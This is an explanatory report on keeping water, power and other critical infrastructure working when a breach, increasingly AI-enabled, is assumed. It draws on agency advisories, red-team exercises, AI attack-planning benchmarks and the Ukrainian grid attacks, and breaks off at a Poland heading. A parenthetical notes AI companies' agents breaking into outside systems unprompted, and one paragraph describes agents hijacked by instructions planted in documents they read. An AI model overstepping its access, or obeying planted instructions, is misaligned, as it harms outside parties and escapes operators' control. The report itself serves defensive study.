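# Keeping Systems Working Safely When an AI-Enabled Breach Is Assumed

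## What it means to assume a breach

In computer security, assuming a breach means planning on the premise that an attacker already controls some part of a system, or will. The premise matters most for electricity, water, transport and medical care, which must keep working, or at least stop without hurting anyone, while an attacker is inside their systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this planning harder because it helps attackers and because AI systems now have access that an attacker can take over.

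A water plant's control screen may show a normal tank level, pump speed and chlorine dose even when intruders have made the plant unsafe. Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has been tampering with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, at US water, energy and local government sites. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other agencies, the intruders altered the data on operators' displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without setting off an alarm. At one site, they loaded a program that let the controller keep doing its ordinary work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

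An operator who knows this has doubts that the screen can't resolve. Sending someone to look at the gauge takes time, and stopping the pumps cuts off the town's supply. A utility that assumed a breach has already decided which functions must continue and who may order a stop, while one that put all its effort into keeping intruders out will face these choices for the first time that night.

### What the premise does and does not claim

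The fullest official version of this assumption is in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper assumes that the adversary "will breach defenses and establish a long-term presence". It describes an attacker with money, skill and patience, who adapts to the defenders and may come in through a supplier.

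The assumption that a breach will happen works more like a design load, the load a structure is built to withstand, than a forecast about every system. A shipbuilder can fit watertight compartments without predicting that the ship will hit a rock, and a utility can plan for an intruder without believing that one is there today. It is enough that a breach is possible, hard to notice and expensive. Ross and colleagues add that how much resilience a system needs depends on how critical it is. A library and a dam can therefore both assume a breach but spend very different amounts preparing for it.

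Prevention still matters when a breach is assumed. NIST lists "prevent or avoid" first among the eight objectives in its guidance, but cautions that it is feasible only "under restricted circumstances". The Iranian campaign is a good reason to keep it first. The intruders reached controllers that were exposed on the public internet. The FBI and its partners advise owners to take these controllers off the public internet and, on one manufacturer's models, to turn a physical switch to the "run" position. Both steps are easy compared with running a water works without being able to see what its equipment is doing.

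Zero trust is easy to confuse with assumed breach because both start from the premise that an attacker may already be inside the network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) compares older office networks to an airport, where staff screen each passenger once and everyone at the gates is then trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. Software checks who is making a request, from what device and with what permission, and a request from inside the building gets no extra trust.

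Zero trust still aims to stop unauthorized access. It limits how far an intruder can move, which helps a lot, but it does not give a utility a way to maintain water pressure once the intruder has a valid login or has rewritten a controller. NIST listed the resilience of zero trust systems to network disruption among the subjects for future research. If the service that checks access requests goes down, it may lock out the operators along with the attacker.

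Operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, poses a further difficulty because old controllers often cannot verify who is sending a command. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other departments and agencies, rejects a blanket transfer of office methods as "neither reasonable nor feasible". With encryption, an expired certificate can halt the plant, so CISA generally prefers digital signatures on messages that stay readable.

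### Anticipate, withstand, recover, adapt

Resilience is the ability to keep delivering essential functions during a compromise and to recover afterwards. It differs from prevention, which keeps attackers out, and detection, which reveals those who get in. Ross and colleagues divide resilience into four goals.

Anticipating means staying prepared, with contingency plans and current knowledge of the threats. At the water works, this might mean keeping a paper record of normal valve positions and rehearsing what to do if operators don't trust the screen.

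To withstand an attack is to continue the essential functions despite it. The NIST guidance adds that this goal does not require detecting the attack. Staff may not notice an intruder, or may blame the odd behaviour on user error, but a mechanical float valve will still close when the tank is full. This goal is the biggest departure from ordinary security practice, where most of the response starts only after an alarm.

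Withstanding a breach requires the owner to know which functions are essential and what they depend on, and both can change over time. This is hard to work out. The US government has spent years trying to list its most important infrastructure assets, but the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that successive programmes have "borne little fruit".

Recovery can begin during the attack, one function at a time, but it is hard to decide how far to trust each restored part. An attacker can also use the confusion of a recovery to gain a new foothold, so a plant that rushes everything back online may let the intruder back in. Finally, adapting means changing the functions or their supporting systems as conditions change. In 2021, Ross and colleagues gave artificial intelligence as an example of such a change in conditions.

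### How the premise reached infrastructure policy

The military and large companies came to distrust the network perimeter at roughly the same time. The US Defense Department's "black core" strategy moved protection from the edge of the network to the individual transaction. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicized a similar idea as "de-perimeterization", and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term zero trust. These ideas were about access, while the concern with operating under attack comes more from military planning. The NIST guidance still uses military vocabulary, describing its purpose as assuring a "mission" in a "contested environment".

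Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, divide the history of cybersecurity into five periods that overlap in practice: isolated machines with little protection, perimeter defence, detection and response, defence led by intelligence about attackers, and, since about 2020, AI-assisted defence built for resilience. The fifth period seems as much their proposal as a description of what most organizations do. They argue that absolute security is neither achievable nor affordable.

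By 2026 the premise had become the public position of CISA, the US government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) reports a June conference speech by Nick Andersen, the agency's acting head. The word "inevitable" comes from the headline, but Andersen did say, "We are going to see an adversarial disruption of our critical infrastructure." He added that operators will not be able to keep everything online and should plan on losing telecommunications. Cybersecurity Dive traces the change of emphasis largely to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking operation inside US infrastructure. A month before the speech, the agency had launched CI Fortify, which ExecutiveGov's *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* describes as guidance for operators in every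 critical sector.

Andersen made a forecast about the country as a whole. It gives an individual utility a reason to assume a breach, but it is not evidence that the utility has an intruder.

### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a tank has to stay two-thirds full. A sensor measures the level and sends it to a controller, which compares it with the target, called the set point. The controller then sends a correction to an actuator, which might open a valve or speed up a motor. The sensor measures the new level, and the loop repeats. On a power grid, the actuator may be a breaker, a heavy switch that disconnects a line. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

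Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software sits above the loops and lets operators monitor and command equipment at many sites. A central server polls each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points when operators want them. The regulation happens on site, and many field devices can follow their own programming without instructions from the centre. The pumps may therefore keep running even if operators lose SCADA and can no longer monitor them.

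The arrangement also explains why the screen in the opening case deserves so little trust. The screen shows what the controllers report, so an attacker who has rewritten a controller or the display software can make it show anything. According to NIST, an attacker might do this to hide an unauthorized change or to frighten the operators into doing the damage themselves. SCADA systems usually have plenty of spare equipment, but NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack, and someone who can rewrite one controller can often rewrite an identical spare.

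Communications are another weak point, and an example from NIST illustrates Andersen's warning about telecommunications. A grid loses the microwave network its SCADA system relies on. Without monitoring and control, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that reaches water treatment and gas pipelines.

OT differs from office IT in ways that affect what people can do after a breach. An office can usually reboot a suspect machine and tolerate the delay, but many industrial processes run continuously, and their owners schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT commonly lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer, so controllers often run software that its maker no longer fixes. Many controllers also keep few logs, so investigators have little evidence to work with. Offices put data first, while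 plants put human safety first and the process second, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Unplugging an infected machine, which is routine in an office, can cause an accident in a plant.

### Running on less, stopping, and not being able to stop

A degraded mode is a planned state in which a system delivers less than normal but keeps its most important functions. NIST recommends designing OT to step down gradually from full automation to emergency operation, in which people do more, and then to manual operation with no automation. A water utility in a degraded mode might send crews to work the valves by hand, keep pressure up for the hospital and the fire hydrants, and greatly reduce the flow to the suburbs.

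A safe state is a condition in which the equipment harms no one, whether or not it still provides its service. For a train this normally means standing still. NIST's example is a rail control system that stops a train before it enters a flooded section of track. The passengers are late and unhurt. (Even here the place matters, since a halt in a tunnel full of smoke is not safe.)

A hospital's power supply has no such resting position, because switching it off stops the ventilators. It has to be fail-operational, meaning designed to keep working after a fault, so hospitals install batteries and generators to take over when the mains supply fails.

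The right response to a suspected breach depends on these distinctions. According to CISA, shutting down early may limit the loss to money if the safety network is compromised, but the owner may reasonably keep operating if the compromise is on an engineering workstation that is already disconnected. The hospital does not have the option of shutting down. Even where a shutdown is possible, it carries a risk, because an attacker who knows that a plant stops at the first suspicion of a breach can halt it just by raising that suspicion.

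### AI as the attacker's tool and as the compromised part

In an AI-enabled attack, AI does a substantial part of the work, whether people direct it or it acts on its own. Li and Zhu describe attackers who use AI models to automate reconnaissance, generate exploits that adapt to the target and coordinate whole campaigns. For the operator at the water works, a rewritten controller is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But AI may change how many attackers can carry out such an attack and how long defenders have between the break-in and the damage. Automated searches that take little effort would find openings like the exposed controllers in the Iranian campaign.

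In the other case, the threat starts inside the system, with an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, credentials and other systems. An attacker who takes over the agent, for example by planting instructions in a document it reads, can do everything the agent is allowed to do. Zero trust helps only partly, because the requests come from a known identity with valid permissions. The remaining defense is containment, which means setting limits outside the agent on what it can reach and how much damage it can do. These limits also help when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. Ross and colleagues count faults and stresses as adversity alongside attacks, and a plant can withstand a bad command regardless of why the agent sent it.

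Both cases apply to the defences that Li and Zhu propose. They would let defensive agents change access rights and isolate machines, and have the agents refer ambiguous or high-impact situations to people. Such an agent could cut an intruder off from the control network, but an intruder who had captured the agent could try to use it to cut off the operators.

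## The case for planning beyond prevention

Few people object to a utility being able to keep operating during a breach. The disagreement is over whether its next dollar or hour of staff time should go to limiting the harm from a breach or to keeping intruders out. The case for limiting harm rests on three claims: AI lets attackers find and use weaknesses faster than operators can fix them, some intrusions will go undetected, and good design can limit the damage when an intrusion succeeds. If all three hold, the next dollar or hour should often go to limiting harm, depending on what the utility has already done and what each measure costs.

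### How fast attackers can move

Frenos, a company that sells security products, tested how well 10 AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Each model received an objective and information about a target, and had to work out the steps to reach the objective. Three of the 10 models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts.

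No model carried out its plan, and some plans might have failed at the first unexpected firewall. Frenos also stands to gain from alarming results, and it didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the work. The scores varied a lot. Three models that the researchers placed at the frontier of capability scored only 17.9% to 31.9%, which is odd because three others of the 10 did much better. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

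The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models carry out attacks in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. They reached the industrial control network just over 16 minutes after a break-in at the network's edge.

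Booz Allen also sells security services, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does not, and its tests support the same conclusion. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt brought a similar gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker can therefore get further by paying for more computing.

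A company can cut off an attacker's access to a model it hosts, but not to an open-weight model the attacker has downloaded. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. It cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the more recent jumps in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

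Attacking a particular controller can be slow work, even with AI. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an exploit, code that lets an outsider run commands on a device, from one WAGO controller model to another. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that the process took hours, cost a few hundred dollars, and eventually ruined the device. That result might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump, though not one who wanted to control it unnoticed. The cost is also much less than a specialist would charge.

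Attackers also need to understand the machinery they want to damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses roughly forty incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most involved ordinary phishing, backdoors or ransomware, and only a handful reached the machinery. In one of those, an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched refrigeration valves to manual and kept them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

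The main uncertainty is how long that lack of knowledge will protect plants. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks says in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) that attackers might once have needed to obtain the devices or study technical manuals closely. Other experts in the article say that AI reduces the time and expertise required, but that the weaknesses are not new.

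### Real intrusions in which AI did much of the work

There is less evidence from real attacks than from laboratories, but some now exists. In one of the better-documented cases, an unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) reports that researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of materials from the intrusion and found substantial evidence that the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of it. The industrial security company Dragos, which helped with the investigation, says the attacker also used commercial AI tools to identify and target an operational technology environment.

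A person was still behind that campaign. In November 2026 Google described an attack with less human involvement. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers are moving from simple prompting to autonomous systems made of several agents. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, names one such system, "exploit_agent", and adds that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. (AI companies' own agents have also broken into outside systems without an attacker directing them.)

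Attackers are also using AI against industrial equipment. In *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, Kovacs (2026) covers a joint August warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other agencies. According to Sabin's August article, the attackers were using an AI-generated exploitation script against a type of device that played a key role in that summer's attacks on US water systems, including those in Minnesota.

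The first claim requires only that attackers find openings faster than owners close them, and many owners close them very slowly. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that published vulnerabilities and hacking campaigns have done little to reduce the amount of important infrastructure left online. The claim therefore looks sound for office networks and for controllers that anyone on the internet can reach, but the evidence for skilled sabotage of a well-guarded plant comes mostly from laboratories.

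### Intrusions that nobody notices

On 25 August 2026, CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory on two tests by its "red teams", which attack organizations with their permission. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for alerts. CISA ran the tests at the same time and with similar methods, one on a government body (Organization A) and the other on a water utility (Organization B).

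The testers entered Organization A through a web application that still had default passwords. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) explains that this access let them send phishing emails from an internal address, which got them onto four workstations. They then took over the domain (the central directory that controls who may log in to what) and reached three sensitive business systems. They also read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

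The security tools raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms buried them, and analysts had limited authority to act. Defenders looked at one real alert and dismissed it because they couldn't work out who owned the server. Google's finding that AI attack tools are noisy is therefore less reassuring, since noise only helps defenders who can pick it out from everything else.

When CISA tested a water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links, and the utility's defenders isolated the three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. For the second half of the exercise, CISA switched to what it calls an "assume breach" model. Utility staff who knew about the test gave the testers a foothold like the one they would have had if nobody had caught them. Two press accounts of the result differ, but both are right because the testers had this help. *Water sector passes, government sector fails*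 (Starks, 2026) has the utility passing in its headline, while *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA as reporting "full domain compromise" at both organizations.

The testers started again from a standard account with no special rights. *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes*, by Trout, a company that sells access gateways, describes their next steps most fully and quotes the advisory at length. The testers found an unencrypted file containing the password for a service account with rights over a server that controls the domain. They then found a saved connection file whose name pointed to the control network. It led them to the bastion host, a guarded machine that is supposed to be the only way into that network, and they opened it with a password from a file transfer service.

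CISA wrote that the testers now had "visibility over the OT network". The Hacker News notes that they did not enter the OT systems themselves. They also did not move a valve or show that they could.

Tests at two organizations that volunteered can't show how often intrusions go unnoticed across the country, but CISA (2023) reported another example from an earlier exercise. Staff at an organization with a "mature cyber posture" never detected the testers, even when the testers deliberately tried to trigger a response.

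The second claim requires only that some intrusions escape notice, and these tests support it well. They also show that detection can work, since the water utility caught the intruders when someone read an ordinary medium-severity alert. Responding in time may become the harder problem. An attacker as fast as Booz Allen's models, starting from the workstation that stayed connected for 20 minutes, might have reached the control network before anyone disconnected the machine. The models ran in a laboratory, not on this network, so the comparison can't predict what would have happened, but it is a reason to rehearse isolation.

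### What held at the water utility

The same exercise offers evidence that design can limit harm. Software that the testers planted on the bastion host tried to connect back to them over the internet. The host blocked outgoing connections, so the testers never gained remote control of it, and this protection did not depend on staff noticing the attack. Running the software also set off an alert, and staff isolated the machine.

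Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, also limited the testers. After taking over the domain, they could enter only the cloud accounts that lacked it. According to Trout, it was the only control that stopped a step from succeeding, while the others caught the testers afterwards. Trout's own product adds such checks, but CISA also reports that they hindered the testers. In CISA's 2023 exercise, the same control kept the team out of one sensitive system.

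The damage was limited in only one respect. By the end, the testers could read any employee's email from the public internet. Measures that protect pumps do little to protect confidential data, and an owner has to decide separately how much each matters.

Real attacks are harder to interpret. In some of the US towns attacked in the summer of 2026, hackers affected water pressure and officials advised boiling water as a precaution. Sabin cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers prompted a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider electricity supply. A grid with enough other generation can lose one plant without customers noticing, which is good design of the whole system. But small effects may also mean that the attackers lacked the skill or desire to do more. Of the three claims, the one about design relies most on engineering and least on evidence from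 attacks so far.

### AI for defenders, default passwords and the risk of an excuse

AI also helps defenders, and it might eventually help them more than it helps attackers. It can find flaws in their software before attackers do, and it may reduce the work of writing machine-checkable proofs that a program has a particular security property. Such a proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs someone thought to test.

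If such proofs spread, attackers will have fewer flaws to find. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the discovery of flaws to peak and then decline as owners fix the underlying problems. In that case, the first claim would weaken with time. But each proof covers only specific properties. A proof might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Even perfect code would not have fixed the weaknesses at the water utility, which were an unencrypted password, an account with too many rights and a login that worked on two systems.

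Another objection is that basic prevention is still cheap and many owners haven't done it. Default passwords let CISA's testers into Organization A, and the Iranian group that tampered with US water controllers found them on the public internet. This objection rules out any blanket rule that resilience comes first. A utility with a default password on its controllers should change it immediately, before buying a spare pump. The argument for limiting harm becomes stronger once the utility has taken the cheap steps and each further reduction in break-ins costs more.

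The premise may also become an excuse. A manager who hears that breaches are inevitable can stop paying to prevent them, then blame the attacker. This risk is real, although neglect of prevention predates the premise. Under the Biden administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, but Sabin notes that it withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

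An owner who assumes a breach and then tests what an intruder could do finds more to repair. If CISA had stopped testing when the water utility caught the phishing emails, the utility would have received an excellent result and kept its unencrypted password. The testers found the reused login that gave access to the control network only because they assumed that detection had failed. An owner who assumes a breach but tests nothing is using the premise as the excuse that critics fear.

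### Patching faster, and the outages of November 2026

Some organizations are trying to counter faster attackers by patching faster. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Anthropic has said that Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in existing software (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

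A series of failures in November 2026 raised the question of whether hurried patches were taking systems down. On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email and Teams services failed worldwide for nearly 24 hours. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the US. The following Monday, JPMorgan Chase's systems were disrupted for hours. The trouble reached other banks too, where some customers found that payments to or from Chase were slow to go through.

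Each organization gave its own explanation, and none blamed AI, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, sets out:

- Microsoft blamed a software bug introduced in July, together with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity. It said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had played a part.
- The FAA said a flood of data on its telecommunications network had destabilized old air traffic equipment, disrupting radar feeds and communications at 17 of its 22 control centres. It had no sign of a cyberattack and was still investigating the root cause.
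- Chase blamed a software bug in systems on its own premises. An FBI official traced the failure to a software release from earlier that Monday.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed AI was behind the failures, citing a technology industry contact whom he wouldn't name. But in the same interview, he called the incidents unrelated and said "with 98% certainty" that they weren't a cyberattack.

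The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches had caused the outages. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rates this claim misleading, noting that it rests on three anonymous sources and that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. Crosscheck also rates the idea that officials were more candid in private as unproven.

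The claim has some support on the record. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the banking outages and to the failure of an internal NSA communications system that week. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also attributed some of the outages to "a deluge of patches". But neither statement identifies a specific patch and shows what it broke.

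For Chase, the accounts could fit together. A bad software release is a software bug, and the release might have been a security patch, but nobody has publicly established that it was. The patch explanation fits Microsoft poorly, because the bug dates from July and the rush of patches came in November. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the government's account of the airspace failure, which is that workers were replacing old copper wires with fibre. That is also a change to an old system that went wrong, but it has no evident connection with AI. The NSA failure rests on the word of Warner's office, which conflicts with the agency's own account. Tangermann also lists a United Airlines outage but gives no cause.

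Hurried patching is dangerous however these disputes end. Steinhauer told Forlini that the volume of fixes puts pressure on staff, who don't always have time to test each one before attackers use the flaw. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, said that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The problem is worse in a plant, where testing and upgrading can interrupt service. Waiting is also risky, as the rush to fix the web programming language PHP in October 2026 showed.

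Faster patching lowers the risk of a breach but raises the risk that a bad patch will cause an outage. Preparing for an outage helps with both. A bank that can return to last week's software within an hour, or a plant that can run for a day without its network, can use that ability whether an intruder or a bad patch caused the trouble.

### An illustrative sum

These choices interact in their effect on expected yearly loss, which is the number of attempted attacks a year multiplied by the share that succeed, the days each outage lasts and the cost of each day. The figures below are invented, with each day of outage costing $1 million.

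| Case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Days per outage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 25% | 10 | $10 million |
| AI triples attempts and doubles success | 12 | 50% | 10 | $60 million |
| Prevention then halves success | 12 | 25% | 10 | $30 million |
| Shorter outages instead | 12 | 50% | 1 | $6 million |
| Both measures | 12 | 25% | 1 | $3 million |

Shortening outages reduces the loss far more than prevention in this example only because the example cuts outage length by 90% and the success rate by 50%. If prevention also achieved a 90% cut, lowering the success rate from 50% to 5%, the loss would be the same $6 million. The formula multiplies the two factors, so an equal percentage cut in either one reduces the loss by the same amount.

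That calculation leaves out the price of each measure, which determines whether it is worth buying. If changing passwords and adding multifactor authentication halves the success rate for $1 million a year, the utility should do that first, since it saves $30 million. If spare equipment and night crews, at $20 million a year, then shorten each outage to one day, they save a further $27 million and are still worth buying. But if prevention had already cut the success rate to 5%, the same crews would save only $5.4 million, far less than they cost. The case for limiting harm is therefore strongest where further prevention has become expensive or has stopped working.

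The sum also gives every day of an outage the same weight. A town with full water tanks may hardly notice the first day but be in serious trouble by the fifth. The sum leaves out injuries, stolen data, and outages that defenders cause by disconnecting a healthy system after a false alarm.

Simultaneous attacks could overturn this result. Imagine ten utilities that each lose $1 million per day of outage and share one repair crew, which can restore one site a day. If the attacks come on well-separated days, each utility is down for one day and the total loss is $10 million. If they all come on the same morning, the first utility waits one day and the last waits ten, for a total of 55 days of outage and a loss of $55 million. AI makes simultaneous attacks more plausible, because a script that works on one controller can be run against every site that uses that controller model. A utility that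 relies on outside help to keep its outages short should find out how many others rely on the same people.

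## What the Ukrainian grid attacks showed

The attackers who hit Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015, 2016 and 2022 are not known to have used AI. Their attacks are still the best available test of whether a grid can work with an attacker inside it, because they reached the control systems and investigators have published much of what followed. An attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 extends the test to a grid with many unstaffed wind and solar farms. Investigators found a small trace of AI in Poland, though not at an energy site.

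### December 2015: three companies lose control of their screens

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies lost control of their workstations. Phil Tonkin writes in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that the attackers moved the operators' mouse cursors in real time. Breakers opened across the region while the operators tried to close them.

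The main account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which three investigators from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, wrote with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing warnings. They concluded that the attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. The attackers first emailed Word and Excel files that installed malware called BlackEnergy 3 on office computers. They then stole passwords and entered the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently lacked multifactor authentication. Each of the three companies ran a different control system, and the attackers learned to operate all of them.

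The three attacks began within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Sources disagree about how many substations were affected. E-ISAC lists 30 at one company, Kyivoblenergo, but elsewhere gives a total of at least 27 for all three companies, which it thought was too low. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, puts the total at more than 50. If Kyivoblenergo counted its own substations correctly, the total must be at least 30.

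The attackers also tried to keep the power off. They wiped workstations and servers with a program called KillDisk and corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control room to the substations. E-ISAC describes this as "blowing the bridges", because even an operator with a clean workstation could no longer send commands to the substations. In at least one company, the attackers set the backup power supply to disconnect so that the company's own buildings or computer rooms would lose power too.

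Thousands of calls also jammed a customer phone line. E-ISAC later judged it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers, though the calls had at first looked like an attempt to hide the extent of the outage from the operators.

In the 2015 attack, the attackers opened the breakers themselves, using valid logins and the power companies' own software. The BlackEnergy malware helped them get in, and KillDisk slowed the recovery. A company that had found and removed BlackEnergy that morning could still have lost power in the afternoon. Some accounts, including De Tomas Colatin's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, blame the malware for the outage, but E-ISAC rejects that explanation.

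### Power back in hours, controls impaired for months

With the communication devices dead, the companies switched to manual operation. De Tomas Colatin notes that the substations needed people on site before they could return to normal. Kyivoblenergo's substations were out for three hours, and SecurityWeek reports that the 2015 outages lasted up to six hours.

The control systems took far longer to recover than the power supply. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, first published on 25 February 2016, draws on a US government team's interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations. By then customers had had their power back for two months, but all three power companies were still running "under constrained operations". The alert doesn't describe the constraints, but a company whose control room can't reach its substations must presumably keep staff near them,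 and it would struggle to handle a storm or a second attack.

The attack's severity depends on whose losses are counted. E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected only a small share of the country's consumers. It thought the companies that were attacked would probably rate the incident as high or critical.

The US team advised owners to plan to run or shut down safely on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", an approach now known as assumed breach. E-ISAC suggested more specific measures. A company could let one workstation control only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, so that an attacker who captured one workstation could not black out the whole area. It could also rehearse cutting off remote access, and pause commands from any machine it no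 longer trusted.

### December 2016: an automated attack near Kyiv

A year later, attackers struck Ukrenergo, the national grid operator. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) describes malware opening every circuit breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv just before midnight. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, dates the attack to 17 December and puts the lost power at about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that hour.

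The malware, known as both Industroyer and CRASHOVERRIDE, sent commands to the breakers itself, whereas in 2015 people had worked them through the operators' screens. It sent the commands at a time its makers had set in advance, and could do so without any connection to them. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), by a researcher at Dragos, identifies it as the first malware to produce the physical effect of a grid attack largely on its own. The paper also calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done. Ukrenergo's operators restored power after about an hour.

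Later analysis made the attack look more dangerous. The malware also contained a tool meant to disable protective relays, which monitor lines and transformers for faults, such as short circuits, and open breakers before the current can destroy the equipment. CCDCOE's summary describes the relays as deactivated, but Dragos concluded in its reassessment that this part of the attack failed. Dragos thinks the blackout was only a first step, and Joe Slowik, who carried out the reassessment, believes the attackers wanted wider outages and physical destruction.

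If that is right, the attackers may have been counting on the operators to restore power quickly. Operators who close breakers while the relays are not working re-energize equipment that nothing will disconnect if a fault occurs, so the quick recovery that worked in 2015 could have caused the damage. Operators need to know that the protection still works before they restore power by hand.

### 2022: an attempt in April and an outage in October

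In April 2022, during Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers planted a successor called Industroyer2 at a regional Ukrainian energy company in an area with more than 2 million residents. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, announced that defenders had detected the attack in progress and stopped it before it caused a blackout. But Packet Storm's *Sandworm Hackers Attempted A Third Blackout In Ukraine* reports that CERT-UA had earlier said in a private advisory that nine substations had temporarily lost power. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The attack may have done some damage before the defenders stopped it, but it clearly did much less than the attackers wanted.

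The attack on 10 October 2022 caused a power outage. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, attribute it to Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. The group had been in the victim's network since at least June and may have had access to the SCADA system for up to three months. It used the victim's own control software, probably to open substation breakers.

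The outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian cities, including the victim's. Proska and colleagues didn't have enough evidence to link the two, but they noted that the attackers might have had their method ready three weeks earlier and waited. Two days after the outage, Sandworm released a wiper, which is malware that destroys data. It ran only on the office network, not on the SCADA system, even though the attackers had already tried to remove their traces from the SCADA system. The researchers suspect that different teams failed to coordinate.

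This attack is of limited use as a test of resilience. Proska and colleagues don't report how many customers lost power, how long the outage lasted or how power was restored. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) describes the outage only as temporary. Missiles were hitting the power system in the same hours, so even a full account might not separate the effects of the hacking from those of the missiles.

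### Poland, December 2025: farms that kept generating

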